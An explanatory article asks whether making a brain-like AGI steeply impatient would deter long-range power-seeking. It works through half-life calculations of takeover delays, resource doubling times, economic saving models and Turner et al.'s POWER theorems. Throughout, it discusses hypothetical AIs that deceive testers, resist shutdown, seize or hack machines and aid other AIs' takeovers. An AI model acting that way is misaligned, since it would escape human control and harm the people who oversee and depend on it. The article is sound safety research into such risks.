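# Would steep discounting make a brain-like AGI less likely to seek long-range power?

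## What is the proposal to make a brain-like AGI impatient?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI that could do the whole range of intellectual work people do, from science to running companies. A common worry is that, whatever its goal, such a system would gather money, computing power and influence as means to that goal, and would resist anyone who tried to switch it off. Because gathering power usually takes time to produce benefits, one simple proposal is to build the AI to care very little about the future. Suppose its concern for a benefit halves with every ten minutes of delay. Six months contain about 26,000 such halvings, so the AI would care practically nothing about a benefit six months away and would never start a scheme to get it.

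In economics, discounting means giving a benefit less weight the later it comes, and impatience here means discounting steeply. The proposal is especially interesting for a brain-like AGI, meaning one built on the learning and motivation principles of the human brain, because its designers would write the source of its motivation themselves. It is also interesting because humans, the only working example of this type of intelligence, are often impatient yet sometimes very ambitious.

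### Where the idea comes from

In February 2019 a member of the discussion forum LessWrong who writes as EulersApprentice posted "Limiting an AGI's Context Temporally". The post starts from the way people value a dollar today above a dollar next year, and suggests giving an AI a far shorter half-life than ours, the half-life being the delay after which a benefit counts for half as much. The example is a paperclip maximizer, the stock thought experiment about an AI that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. This AI knows that a ten-minute phone call would set off a plan to take over the world and yield octillions of paperclips half a year later. With a short enough half-life it skips the call and makes paperclips the ordinary way. (A rough estimate in the post puts the break-even point at about 100 half-lives.)

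EulersApprentice meant this for prototypes. Designers would test an AI with a very short half-life, learn from its mistakes while they were still small, and lengthen the half-life towards the human one as they grew more confident. A commenter objected that such an AI might throw a brick at you because it wouldn't care where the brick would be two seconds later. EulersApprentice accepted this risk, replying that a thrown brick is better than an AI with "the patience to take over the entire world" and gives the designers a clue about what is wrong with the AI's goals.

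Another LessWrong post, *Two Stupid AI Alignment Ideas*, gives a more precise version of the testing argument. Testers offer an AI the chance to steal resources and make ten extra paperclips. A patient AI with bad goals may well decline, because theft would get it switched off, while good behaviour would earn it trust and, a week later, an opportunity to turn the mass of the Earth into 6 × 10²⁷ paperclips. The testers therefore can't distinguish it from an AI with good goals. If the AI instead discounts the future at 35% an hour, next week's paperclips are worth only about 0.0002 of a paperclip today, so it steals the resources and reveals its bad goals.

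*Can time preferences make AI safe?* replaces the half-life with a deadline. It considers an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, whose utility is zero from a set date onward. The post assumes that a deceptive scheme succeeds only some time after the AI thinks of it. If the deadline falls in between, the scheme is worthless to the oracle. The oracle might even describe the scheme to its human operators if doing so earned it an immediate reward, which would help them keep watch on other AIs. The proposal requires a clock that the oracle cannot tamper with, and the post suggests special hardware driven by a physical process such as radioactive decay.

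A deadline gives full weight to everything before it and none to anything after it, while a half-life shrinks the weight smoothly without ever quite reaching zero. AI safety researchers use the term myopia for an even stronger focus on the short term. In its most extreme form, according to LessWrong's *Myopia* page, an agent considers only immediate rewards. *Open Problems with Myopia* (March 2021) explains the appeal. Deception sacrifices reward now for reward later, so an agent that doesn't care about later reward should not deceive.

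An earlier post, *Continually-adjusted discounted preferences*, already mentions discount rates of 90% a second or more as a way to keep an agent's time horizon short. The later posts add the idea of using impatience as a safety measure against ambition in particular. But all of these posts imagine a rather abstract agent, with a discount rate written into its utility function, and a brain has no obvious place for such a number.

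### What a brain-like AGI is

Steven Byrnes, a researcher at the Astera Institute, gives the fullest account of how a brain-like AGI might work and go wrong. He divides the brain into two parts. The Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, makes up more than 90% of the brain. It starts out unable to do anything useful and acquires knowledge and habits over a lifetime. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains the species' innate machinery and, among other functions, sends rewards to the Learning Subsystem. Byrnes argues in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* that every human desire, including compassion and the desire for justice, comes directly or indirectly from those rewards.

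Neuroscientists disagree about whether the cortex learns from scratch. Byrnes expects most evolutionary psychologists to reject the claim, likely including Steven Pinker and Leda Cosmides. The dispute matters somewhat less for an AGI than for the brain, since engineers could build the two-part arrangement whether or not evolution did.

In that arrangement, the reward function marks what is happening, or being thought, as good or bad. In people, it makes pain bad and eating when hungry good. The system also learns a value function, or critic, which estimates how much reward a situation or plan will lead to. For example, walking to the shop brings no reward itself, but a person who has learned that the shop sells biscuits will see value in the walk because eating a biscuit brings reward.

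Designers of a brain-like AGI would have, in Byrnes's phrase, a "reward function slot" in the source code, and could put anything they liked into it. They could in principle choose the discounting too. Byrnes thinks of the brain as running a variety of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error to collect reward. The textbook agent in that field does not maximize its reward at the next moment alone. It maximizes a weighted sum of all the rewards to come:

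r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one time step later, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward's weight once for every step of delay. An agent with γ at 0 counts only the present reward, while one with γ close enough to 1 gives the thousandth reward nearly as much weight as the first. The value function estimates the sum of these weighted rewards.

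Lowering the discount factor, γ, is a simple change to the training procedure, but it may not make the finished agent impatient. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that economists treat the discount factor as a basic fact about somebody's preferences, whereas AI engineers often treat it as a tuning parameter. Engineers have mathematical reasons to use one, because it keeps an endless sum of rewards finite and makes successive estimates of value converge on a single answer. In a brain-like design, whether a low γ also describes what the agent wants depends on how the value function gets its estimates, on which Byrnes has a particular view.

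### Two shapes of impatience

Exponential discounting multiplies a reward's weight by the same factor, γ, for each step of delay. A reward t steps away therefore has weight γᵗ, and the half-life is ln 2 / (−ln γ) steps, or about 69 steps when γ = 0.99. How impatient this is depends on the length of a step, which the designers also choose. With γ = 0.99, the half-life is a little over a minute if each step lasts a second, and more than two months if each lasts a day.

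A related measure is the effective horizon, roughly how far ahead an agent's choices are sensitive to consequences. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus et al., 2019) describes it as the distance far beyond which the agent neglects rewards. A common rule of thumb is 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is 100 steps for γ = 0.99, but more than a third of the total weight still lies beyond that point. Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), defines the horizon more strictly as the number of steps needed to include all but a small fraction ε of the total weight. For exponential discounting, this equals log ε / log γ, rounded up. Ignoring the last 1% of the weight (ε = 0.01) gives an agent with γ = 0.99 a horizon of 459 steps.

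Fedus and colleagues show that discounting is equivalent to a risk that the rewards will stop. An agent that values a reward half as much for every ten minutes of delay behaves like a fully patient agent that has a 50% chance of losing all future rewards in each ten-minute period.

People and animals often discount hyperbolically rather than exponentially. They give a reward at delay D the weight 1/(1 + kD), where k sets the steepness. This curve is steep for short delays and shallow for long ones. The table compares an exponential and a hyperbolic agent that give the same weight to a reward ten minutes away (k is 0.1 per minute).

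| Delay | Exponential weight | Hyperbolic weight |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 hour | 1/64 | 1/7 |
| 1 day | about 4.5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 1/145 |
| 6 months | about 10⁻⁷⁹¹¹ | about 1/26,000 |

The two agents would make the same choices between a treat now and a treat in ten minutes, but very different ones when the delay is six months. The exponential agent would make no effort to get any prize the physical universe could hold if it had to wait that long. The hyperbolic agent would choose the delayed prize over an immediate one if it were more than about 26,000 times as large, and octillions of paperclips far exceed that threshold. Human-like hyperbolic impatience, even with a "half-life" of ten minutes, would therefore not stop the paperclip maximizer in the 2019 post from making the phone call.

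Hyperbolic discounting also produces preference reversals, in which an agent changes its mind about two rewards only because time has passed. When the hyperbolic agent in the table chooses between 10 paperclips now and 15 in ten minutes, it takes the 10, because the later 15 are worth only 7.5 to it now. When it chooses between 10 paperclips in sixty minutes and 15 in seventy, the options are worth about 1.4 and 1.9, so it plans to wait for the 15. But once the hour has passed, it faces the first choice again and takes the 10.

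The exponential agent chooses the 10 in both cases. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) explains that the relative weight of two rewards k steps apart is γᵏ no matter when the first one comes, so the agent's preference between them cannot flip. EulersApprentice asked for this property in the discussion under the original post, saying that if a result in 10 seconds is worth twice as much as one in 20 seconds, then a result in 10 minutes 10 seconds must be worth twice as much as one in 10 minutes 20 seconds. *Two Stupid AI Alignment Ideas* insists on an exponential curve because an agent that can foresee its own preference reversals has a motive to rewrite its preferences.

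### Why power seems to need a future

Power-seeking is acting to gain or keep resources, influence or options, including by avoiding shutdown. The reason to expect it from an AI is instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with many different goals have reason to seek the same means. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) traces the thesis to Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom and observes that many, if not all, of the means they listed are forms of power. Staying switched on is the clearest example, since an agent that has been shut down can't pursue its goal. Money, information and better reasoning also let an agent do more.

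Most of these means take time or resources now and bring a benefit only later. An hour spent acquiring servers could have gone to making paperclips, so it makes sense only if the servers go on to make more paperclips than the hour would have. Byrnes likewise attributes instrumental convergence in brain-like AGI to preferences about the state of the world in the future, most centrally weeks or months away or longer, because investments in future options then have time to produce a benefit. Without concern for those weeks and months, the investment looks like a loss.

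Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that the argument for AI risk slides from the claim that power would help many agents reach their goals to the claim that many agents will pursue it, and then to the much stronger claim that they will pursue it to a catastrophic degree. Thorstad has no doubt that money would serve many personal goals, but would not rob a bank even with a guarantee of getting away with it, because other people's welfare and the rule of law also matter. Such scruples block the step from power being useful to agents pursuing it. Impatience acts on an earlier step, by making delayed power useless for the agent's goal. If an agent in effect wants paperclips within the hour, power that arrives months later does not help it. But an agent that is impatient and has no scruples would refrain from robbing the bank only if the robbery took too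 long.

### Three claims in one

People who like the proposal tend to say that an impatient AI "wouldn't bother" with power. This can mean that impatience removes the AI's motive for seeking power, weakens it, or changes which kinds of power the AI seeks, and each claim needs different evidence.

The oracle with a deadline is supposed to remove the incentive to seek long-range power. By definition, it does this for schemes that mature after the deadline, but not necessarily for faster ones. *Can time preferences make AI safe?* acknowledges this by making the oracle's honesty depend on either a short enough horizon or large-scale deception being too slow to fit inside it. How long a takeover needs depends on the AI's abilities and the defences around it, so a designer who sets the deadline has to guess it.

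Discounting with a half-life only weakens the motive. A benefit six months away still has a little weight, so whether the AI pursues it depends on what it would have to give up. If making the phone call means losing ten minutes of paperclip production, the AI won't make it. But if the call uses only a line and a processor that would otherwise be idle, an ideal maximizer will make it for even a tiny benefit. Weakening the motive may still be enough for safety, because the danger lies in what Thorstad calls pursuit to a catastrophic degree, and plenty of people want money without being a threat to anyone.

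The claim that impatience redirects the motive to seek power is the most worrying, and the hardest to rule out by adjusting γ. An AI with a ten-minute half-life still benefits from power it can gain quickly, because it will make more paperclips in the next ten minutes if nobody switches it off and if it takes over the machines next door. Gaining power slowly doesn't always require patience either. Suppose the machines it seizes make paperclips and also help it seize more machines, with little loss to either activity. Each seizure would then bring a net gain in paperclips within minutes, and the AI could have a great deal of power by the end of the year without ever planning more than an afternoon ahead.

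## How steep must discounting be before seizing power stops paying?

The longer an AI would need to take over, the further ahead it has to care about consequences for the takeover to pay. If it would need ten years, it has to care about what happens after those ten years. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith lists an "adequate temporal horizon" as a precondition for any rational takeover attempt, meaning that the AI must care about consequences far enough ahead to gain power and then use it for whatever it wants. His example is an AI that has to fetch coffee within five minutes. If it can't take over the world in that time, doing so won't help it fetch the coffee.

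The time horizon an AI needs therefore depends on how fast it can work. Carlsmith expects many takeover plans to require a fair amount of patience, and thinks the classic case for AI risk is weak on this point. Companies will want AIs that can make money over the next year, for example, so those AIs will have to care about the next year. Writers on AI risk often assume that an AI will care about the whole future of the reachable universe, but that doesn't follow from its having to care about the next year.

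Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) also want regulators to treat a long horizon as a warning sign. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, published in *Science*, they argue that long-term planning agents in general have an incentive to deceive people and thwart human control, and that tests are unlikely to expose this tendency in a sufficiently capable agent. They would forbid developers to build such agents and would strictly control the resources needed to do so. Osogami, in *Position* (2025), would instead regulate agents by the sequences of actions they take autonomously. An agent that never looks more than an hour ahead can still take a very long sequence of actions, so it could be regulated under Osogami's criterion but not under the first.

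### Counting half-lives

Suppose a takeover would bring an AI a prize R times as valuable as what it gives up, after a delay T. If the AI's half-life is h, the weight of the prize halves T/h times over that delay. The takeover therefore pays when

R × 2^(−T/h) > 1, which is the same as T < h × log₂ R.

The same condition holds for an AI that could make paperclips at a constant rate forever. If it instead stops production for a time T and then makes them R times as fast, it does better for exactly the same values of T.

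The 2019 post that proposed a short half-life put R at about 10³⁰. This is the number of one-gram paperclips that would equal the Earth's mass, increased by a couple of orders of magnitude to include the benefit of being left undisturbed. 10³⁰ is close to 2¹⁰⁰, so the post's break-even point is about 100 half-lives. The table gives the longest delay at which a takeover is still worthwhile, for this value of R and some smaller ones.

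| Half-life | R = 10 | R = 10³ | R = 10⁶ | R = 10³⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 3.3 seconds | 10 seconds | 20 seconds | 100 seconds |
| 1 day | 3.3 days | 10 days | 20 days | 100 days |
| 1 year | 3.3 years | 10 years | 20 years | 100 years |

The acceptable delay depends much more on the half-life than on the size of the prize. It is proportional to the half-life, whereas raising the prize from a million to 10³⁰ only multiplies it by five. With a half-life of one second, even the larger prize isn't worth pursuing if the takeover needs more than two minutes. A half-life of one year rules out hardly any takeovers, because the AI would accept a delay of about a century, and an AI able to take over the world probably wouldn't need that long.

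This is a problem for the plan of starting prototypes with a very short half-life and gradually lengthening it to a human one. An investor who discounts at 5% a year has a half-life of about 14 years. An AI with that half-life would wait 1,400 years for the largest prize in the table, so discounting would stop providing protection long before the designers reached their target.

If the takeover succeeds with probability p and the AI gets nothing otherwise, its expected reward falls from R to pR. A 1% chance of success shortens the longest delay the AI would accept by 6.6 half-lives, and a one-in-a-million chance shortens it by about 20. Slowing a takeover can therefore work as well as making success less likely. If the AI has a half-life of one day, defences that add a week to the takeover deter it as much as defences that divide its chance of success by 128.

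### Goals that are easy to satisfy

The calculation so far treats 10³⁰ paperclips as 10³⁰ times as good as one. For most goals people would deliberately give an AI, additional resources stop helping long before that point. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* recommends that companies try to make AIs value each additional unit of resources less than the one before, whatever else the AIs end up wanting. A relatively small payment for cooperating could then be more attractive to an AI than a risky attempt at takeover.

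Impatience is more effective when the AI has less to gain from a takeover. Suppose an AI expects to make 1,000 paperclips and values them by their base-10 logarithm, so that 1,000 are worth 3 and 10³³ are worth 33. A takeover that multiplies its paperclips by 10³⁰ multiplies their value to the AI by only 11, so it will wait at most 3.5 half-lives. With a half-life of one year, that is three and a half years, compared with a century if it valued every paperclip equally. An AI that wants only ten paperclips and could otherwise make just one has almost the same limit, because a takeover can multiply what it values by at most 10.

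The extreme case is an AI from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book, which Carlsmith discusses. The AI has to make at least one paperclip, and takes over the world so that it can keep checking that it has succeeded. If it is already 99.9% sure of success, a takeover could raise that to at most 100%, an improvement by a factor of 1.001. If the AI had to put off making its paperclip until after the takeover, it would refuse to wait more than 13 hours, even with a half-life of a year. A bounded goal and a moderate half-life can therefore together deter an AI that neither would deter alone, as long as the takeover delays something the AI wants.

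### The same calculation for a hyperbolic agent

A hyperbolic agent gives a benefit at delay D the weight 1/(1 + kD), so a delayed prize is worth having when R > 1 + kD, which means the delay must be shorter than (R − 1)/k. This limit grows linearly with the prize, while the exponential agent's limit grows only with the prize's logarithm. With k = 1 per day, the hyperbolic agent gives half weight to a benefit one day away, as does an exponential agent with a half-life of one day, but their limits are very different.

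| Prize | Exponential, half-life 1 day | Hyperbolic, k = 1 per day |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 days | 9 days |
| 10³ | 10 days | 2.7 years |
| 10⁶ | 20 days | 2,700 years |
| 10³⁰ | 100 days | 2.7 × 10²⁷ years |

The hyperbolic agent would wait ten years for a prize about 3,650 times as large as what it gives up. The exponential agent would need a prize about 10¹⁰⁹⁹ times as large. People and animals discount more like the hyperbolic agent, so an AI that was impatient in the same way would have a reason to pursue very slow routes to power if the prize were large.

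The difference is larger still when power brings a continuing income, as it usually does. For the exponential agent, one paperclip a day forever is worth about as much as 1.4 paperclips now. For the hyperbolic agent, the first ten years of that income are worth about 8 paperclips now and the first billion years about 27, and the total has no upper limit. If the hyperbolic agent believed its power would last forever, it would give up any finite number of paperclips now to get it. Realistic doubts about the far future would keep the total finite, but the agent's impatience alone would not.

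A hyperbolic agent may still fail to follow through on a plan, because its preferences can reverse as an immediate temptation nears. Carlsmith lists the ability to stick to a plan, which he calls "adequate execution coherence", as a separate precondition for takeover. He compares an agent without it to a person who resolves to go to the gym every day and doesn't. But relying on an AI's weakness of will would not remove its reason to want power.

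### When resources grow faster than the agent discounts

A takeover with a single prize at the end is a simplification. More often, an AI could use the power it has to gain more. It might use its machines to build more machines, or its money to make more money, and it can stop and spend the proceeds whenever it likes.

Suppose its resources double every d years when it reinvests everything. One unit left to grow for t years becomes 2^(t/d) units, and a benefit t years away has weight 2^(−t/h). The discounted value of waiting is therefore

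2^(t/d) × 2^(−t/h) = 2^(t(1/d − 1/h)).

This is greater than 1 when d is less than h, so accumulating resources is worthwhile if they double in less time than the agent's half-life. The rule is consistent with the estimate of 100 half-lives, because growing by a factor of 10³⁰ takes about 100 doublings. But here the agent never has to look 100 half-lives ahead. Doubling once and then spending everything is better than spending everything now, and the agent faces the same choice after each doubling. It can end up with 10³⁰ times its original resources by repeatedly making a plan that covers one doubling.

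If growth continued at this rate forever, the agent would have no reason to stop and make paperclips, since waiting longer would always be better. Real growth slows when materials, energy or opportunities run short. The agent then stops accumulating once the gain from adding to its stock no longer outweighs the delay at its discount rate, so a shorter half-life makes it stop earlier. In a simple model where the growth rate falls steadily to zero as the stock approaches a ceiling, a fully patient agent builds up to half the ceiling, because that stock gives the largest sustainable yield. An agent whose half-life is twice the initial doubling time stops at a quarter of the ceiling. If the half-life is shorter than the initial doubling time, the agent never starts accumulating.

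Economists use the same rule to explain who saves. In a model that Andolfatto and Redekop (1998), in *Heterogeneous time preference and the distribution of wealth*, take as their starting point, a person accumulates capital if and only if

β(1 − δ + r) > 1.

Here β is the person's discount factor for one period, r is the return on capital and δ is the fraction of capital that wears out in each period. Somebody with a half-life of one year has β = 1/2, and would save only if capital, net of wear and tear, at least doubled every year. Andolfatto and Redekop then give everyone a constant chance of dying in each period, which raises the return needed to make saving worthwhile. A high risk of shutdown would likewise discourage an AI from investing, though it would also give the AI a reason to reduce that risk.

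### What happens when agents differ in patience

Andolfatto and Redekop's rule affects who owns capital in a society where some people are more patient than others. Becker (1980), in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, proved that if households can save but not borrow, wealth and consumption stay constant in only one state, where the most patient household owns all the capital and everyone else lives on wages. Suppose one household discounts at 3% a year and the others at 5%. The patient household keeps saving as long as capital returns more than 3%, which makes capital more plentiful and lowers its return. Once the return falls below 5%, the other households do better by selling their capital and spending the money.

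The economist Frank Ramsey conjectured this in 1928, describing a society divided into "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level". Becker's proof covers only the constant state, and later economists found that an economy in his model need not settle into it. In one example, even the most patient household keeps returning to zero capital. *On Ramsey's conjecture* (Mitra and Sorger, 2013) shows that these complications come from dividing time into separate periods. When time is continuous, as in Ramsey's original paper, the most patient household always owns everything after some finite time. Impatient households do even worse if they can borrow. The paper cites a 1982 result by Truman Bewley that, with complete markets, the consumption of every household except the most patient eventually falls to zero.

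These results give some support to the idea that an impatient AI would be less likely to seek long-range power. In an economy full of patient savers, it would have no reason to hold on to capital and would sell its servers to a more patient buyer. But the results also imply that making one AI impatient does little to limit a population of AIs, because if designers choose different discount half-lives, resources will tend to move towards the most patient systems.

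Several features of real life weaken the tendency. Andolfatto and Redekop get a more ordinary distribution of wealth by letting people die and leave their fortunes to heirs who may be less patient. In *Strategic Growth with Recursive Preferences* (2016), where the discount rate is not fixed and agents take account of one another's behaviour, every agent keeps some capital. All the households in these models respect one another's property. An AI willing to steal could increase its resources much faster than the market return, so the market return would be a poor guide to how impatient it must be before seizing power stops paying.

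Full automation would also change the mechanism. In Becker's model, saving lowers the return on capital because capital needs workers. Trammell and Patel illustrate this with hammers in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025): a third hammer is less useful than the first two to someone with only two hands. Robots would supply the hands, so capital could keep accumulating without its return collapsing. Trammell and Patel conclude that, without heavy redistribution, almost everything would eventually belong to those who start richest, save most patiently, invest with the right tolerance for risk and can commit to continuing.

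In such an economy, a moderately impatient agent would own a shrinking share of the total but could still become very powerful. In the standard economic model, an optimal saver's wealth grows at the rate (G − ρ)/η, where G is the growth rate with everything reinvested, ρ is the discount rate and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If capital can double every year and η is 1, a perfectly patient agent's capital doubles every year. The capital of an agent that values rewards half as much for every two years of delay doubles every two years. If the two start equal, the impatient agent has only 3% of their combined capital after ten years, but that is still 32 times what it started with.

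### How fast could an AI's resources double?

Comparing the doubling time with the half-life requires an estimate of the doubling time. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, has made the most detailed estimates. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) starts from US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Binder then calculates the maximum rate at which the existing machines and factories could produce more of themselves if robots and AI replaced all human labour. Physical output would double roughly every year, or every 20 months if half of it went to uses other than making more machines and factories.

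Binder's earlier series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, allows for robots, computing, costlier raw materials and construction delays, and estimates a doubling time of 1.2 years if factories run as they would in a wartime emergency, or nine months if they never stop. These figures assume today's production methods. The third part of the series estimates that methods adapted to cheap robot labour, but still without new technology, would shorten the doubling time to between four and eight months.

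An AI whose only route to power was to build up an industrial economy would therefore need a discounting half-life of at least several months for the project to be worthwhile. A half-life of a day or a week would be far too short. Growth would also start more slowly than these rates suggest, because today's economy makes too few of the right machines. Binder estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double the first time and another two to double again.

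Individual investments could have rates of return well above the economy's growth rate, though. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock would earn back its price in six weeks if it replaced labour that costs $30 an hour. If an asset keeps earning for years after that, it is worth buying for an owner whose half-life is longer than about 0.7 times the payback period, or 29 days for this robot. The same series estimates a payback period of about a week for a server that does the cognitive work of more than a hundred people, so an owner with a half-life of five days would buy it. Such returns would not last. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) observes that outside capital would flood into robots until the market was saturated. But an impatient AI would have the most reason to invest during the early period of very high returns.

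Better technology could make doubling times much shorter. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses living things as a guide to what is physically possible. Duckweed, a small floating plant, can double its mass within two days, and one bacterium, *Vibrio natriegens*, reportedly needs under ten minutes. Evolution cannot accept a large short-term loss for faster growth later, so industry might eventually do better. If an AI could expand its resources as fast as duckweed grows, a discounting half-life of two days would be long enough to make accumulation worthwhile. Even the original proposal's ten-minute half-life is slightly too long to deter an AI whose resources grow as fast as the bacterium.

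Copying software is probably the more immediate concern, because an AI that breaks into existing computers doesn't have to wait for anyone to mine copper or pour concrete. Its doubling time depends on how quickly it can find and exploit the next vulnerable machine, and Binder's figures place no limit on that.

### Plans that cost almost nothing

All these calculations compare a later benefit with something the agent gives up now. They don't apply to a scheme that requires giving up nothing, like the phone call made on an otherwise idle line, and an obvious worry is that many schemes might require giving up almost nothing.

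An exponential agent would accept a takeover campaign of any length if the campaign used none of its output, but using even a tiny fraction sets a limit. Suppose the campaign uses a fraction f of the agent's output while it lasts, and the agent keeps making paperclips with the rest. The longest acceptable campaign is then roughly log₂ R + log₂(1/f) half-lives, where R is the size of the prize. Halving f adds one half-life. Cutting it to a millionth of the agent's output adds 20, which raises the limit for a prize of 10³⁰ from 100 half-lives to 120. If the agent has a half-life of ten minutes and the campaign takes six months, the campaign would have to use less than about one part in 10⁷⁸⁸⁰ of its output, which is far less than a single second of thought on an otherwise busy processor would use.

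Ordinary computer arithmetic might remove even the theoretical incentive. The smallest positive number in the standard 64-bit format is 2⁻¹⁰⁷⁴, so a discount weight that halves every ten minutes rounds to exactly zero after about seven and a half days. If the scheme's rewards all arrive later than that, a calculation that uses the weight directly gives the agent no reason to start the scheme or to avoid it. If starting really has no downside, the choice might depend on habit or chance.

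Hyperbolic agents are much more sensitive to how much a plan requires up front. The longest delay they will accept is roughly the ratio of the reward to the resources spent, divided by the discount rate k, so they will wait a thousand times as long for the same reward if the plan uses a thousandth of the resources. With k = 1 per day, an agent would spend a millionth of a day's output on a plan that returned one day's output 2,700 years later. A human-like AI with idle capacity might therefore start many slow projects for gaining influence, because each would use so little of that capacity.

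How much an AI would sacrifice by taking over the world depends on what else it wants. Carlsmith notes that Bostrom's paperclip-checking AI makes sense only if a takeover requires practically no sacrifice. He contrasts it with somebody who wants to make one paperclip and also to spend the next week with their family. If taking over the world required a month away for hacking and construction, this person could easily prefer to stay home and be slightly less certain about the paperclip. Impatience strengthens that preference because the week with the family comes first. Impatience gives present losses more weight, so it deters an AI only to the extent that seizing power would require giving up something in the present. It would not deter an AI that has nothing it wants to do this week.

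No discount rate deters an AI from seizing machines that are immediately worth the effort. A person or another AI with long-term ambitions could also reward an impatient AI immediately for its help, and the impatient AI would have no reason to care what the help was for. Carlsmith mentions a more exotic case, in which an AI with a very short horizon helps another AI take over because it suspects it is in a simulation that will reward it immediately. He doesn't consider this scenario central, but an ordinary reward would work just as well.

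Steep discounting can also make an agent gamble on unlikely ways of getting a future benefit now. *Continually-adjusted discounted preferences* gives the example of an agent that discounts at 10% a year and thinks there is a 0.1% chance that time travel is possible. A benefit 70 years away has only about 0.06% of the weight of the same benefit today, so the agent would do better to gamble on sending it back to the present than to enjoy it for certain when it arrives. At 90% a second, the weight drops below one in a million after six seconds, and even far less plausible ways of avoiding the wait become attractive. Designers could try to prevent this by making the agent certain that time travel is impossible, but they would then be relying on a fixed belief as well as a discount rate.

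## What do the theorems on power-seeking and shutdown say about patience?

We can calculate what power is worth to a paperclip maximizer because we know its goal. Designers of a brain-like AGI may not know exactly what their system will want, so several researchers have tried to prove results that hold for many goals at once. The best known result, from *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), is that in many environments, most reward functions give an agent a reason to keep its options open. Some of the paper's results hold however impatient the agent is, while others require it to be almost perfectly patient.

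### POWER in a small example

Turner and colleagues define an agent's POWER, in capitals to distinguish it from the everyday word, as its average ability to achieve goals from its current position. To calculate it, you pick a reward function at random, work out how much discounted reward a perfect planner could collect from that position, and average the answer over all the reward functions you might have picked. In symbols,

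POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V\*(s, γ) − R(s)].

V\* is the largest total discounted reward the agent can get starting from state s. R(s) is the reward for being in s, which the formula subtracts because the agent can't influence it. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns the remainder into an average reward per step, so POWER stays finite as γ approaches 1.

The main example is a tiny world in which an agent starts at a junction and can shut down for good, enter a room on the left or enter a room on the right. Each room has an entrance and, beyond that, an upper and a lower state. The agent can stay in either state of the right-hand room for as long as it likes, but in the left-hand room it can stay only in the lower state, because the upper one leads back down after a single step.

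Suppose the reward in each state is a random number between 0 and 1. After shutdown the agent gets the same reward forever, which averages 1/2, so POWER there is 1/2. In the lower state of the right-hand room, the agent can pick the better of two states and stay in it. The larger of two random numbers averages 2/3, so POWER is 2/3. In the lower state of the left-hand room, the agent can get the better of the two rewards on every odd-numbered step, but only the lower state's reward, which averages 1/2, on even-numbered steps. After discounting, POWER is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ).

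| State | γ = 0 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Left-hand room, lower state | 0.667 | 0.611 | 0.583 |
| Right-hand room, lower state | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |

Impatience removes the difference between the two rooms, because an agent that cares only about the next step doesn't mind that it can't stay in the upper state. But it doesn't narrow the gap between either room and shutdown. By this measure, an agent that has shut down is worse off at every discount factor.

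However, POWER is an average per step, so it doesn't show how much reward an agent would give up to get more of it. Multiplying POWER by γ/(1 − γ) gives the total. This factor is 99 for γ = 0.99 and only 1/9 for γ = 0.1. In this example, if γ is 0.99, the future is worth 16.5 more units of reward in the right-hand room than in the shutdown state. The difference falls to 0.17 if γ is 0.5 and to 0.02 if γ is 0.1. An impatient agent may still rank the options in the same order as a patient one, but it would give up far less reward to get the one it prefers.

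### What "most reward functions" means

Some reward functions make shutdown the best option, so no theorem can show that every agent avoids it. Turner and colleagues instead consider every way of shuffling a reward function's rewards among the states. They say a claim holds for "most" reward functions if, whichever function you start with, at least as many shuffles support the claim as contradict it.

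If a reward function gives 1 to a single state and 0 to the rest, it has eight shuffles in this example, one for each state. Three put the reward in the left-hand room, three put it in the right-hand room, one puts it on shutdown and one on the starting position. Going right is therefore better than shutting down in three shuffles and worse in one. Going right and going left tie, with three shuffles each, and a tie is enough for "most" in this sense.

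Going right is better under at least as many reward functions as going left. The right-hand room offers everything the left-hand room does, plus the chance to stay in the upper state. Each reward function that makes left strictly better therefore has a matching one, with the two rooms' rewards swapped, that makes right strictly better.

This way of counting gives every shuffle equal weight. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers are more likely to choose some reward functions than others and usually try to choose good ones.

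### Which results need patience?

Two of the theorems hold at every discount factor. The first is that states with more options tend to have more POWER, and the second is that actions that keep more options open tend to be optimal. Both require a symmetry in which one set of possible futures contains an exact copy of another, including its timing. The left-hand and right-hand rooms satisfy this condition. Shutdown and the right-hand room don't satisfy it for the second theorem, because shutdown takes effect at once, whereas the agent has to pass through an entrance to settle in the room.

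To prove that agents tend to avoid shutdown, Turner and colleagues set γ to 1, so the agent maximises only the average reward where it ends up, and temporary rewards don't matter. Such agents tend to end up in larger sets of final states, and since shutdown is only one state, most reward functions favour ending up somewhere else. This theorem doesn't require the exact timing to match, so it applies to many more environments. In Pac-Man, for example, a player about to run into a ghost on the left could reach thousands of other outcomes by turning right, so most reward functions favour turning right, including ones unrelated to the game's score.

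Turner and colleagues also conjecture that, when γ is close to 1, optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of everyone else. This is the claim most relevant to a takeover, and they neither prove it nor extend it to impatient agents. They do prove that POWER changes continuously with γ, so an action that strictly increases POWER at γ = 1 also does so for γ close enough to 1, with the threshold depending on the environment.

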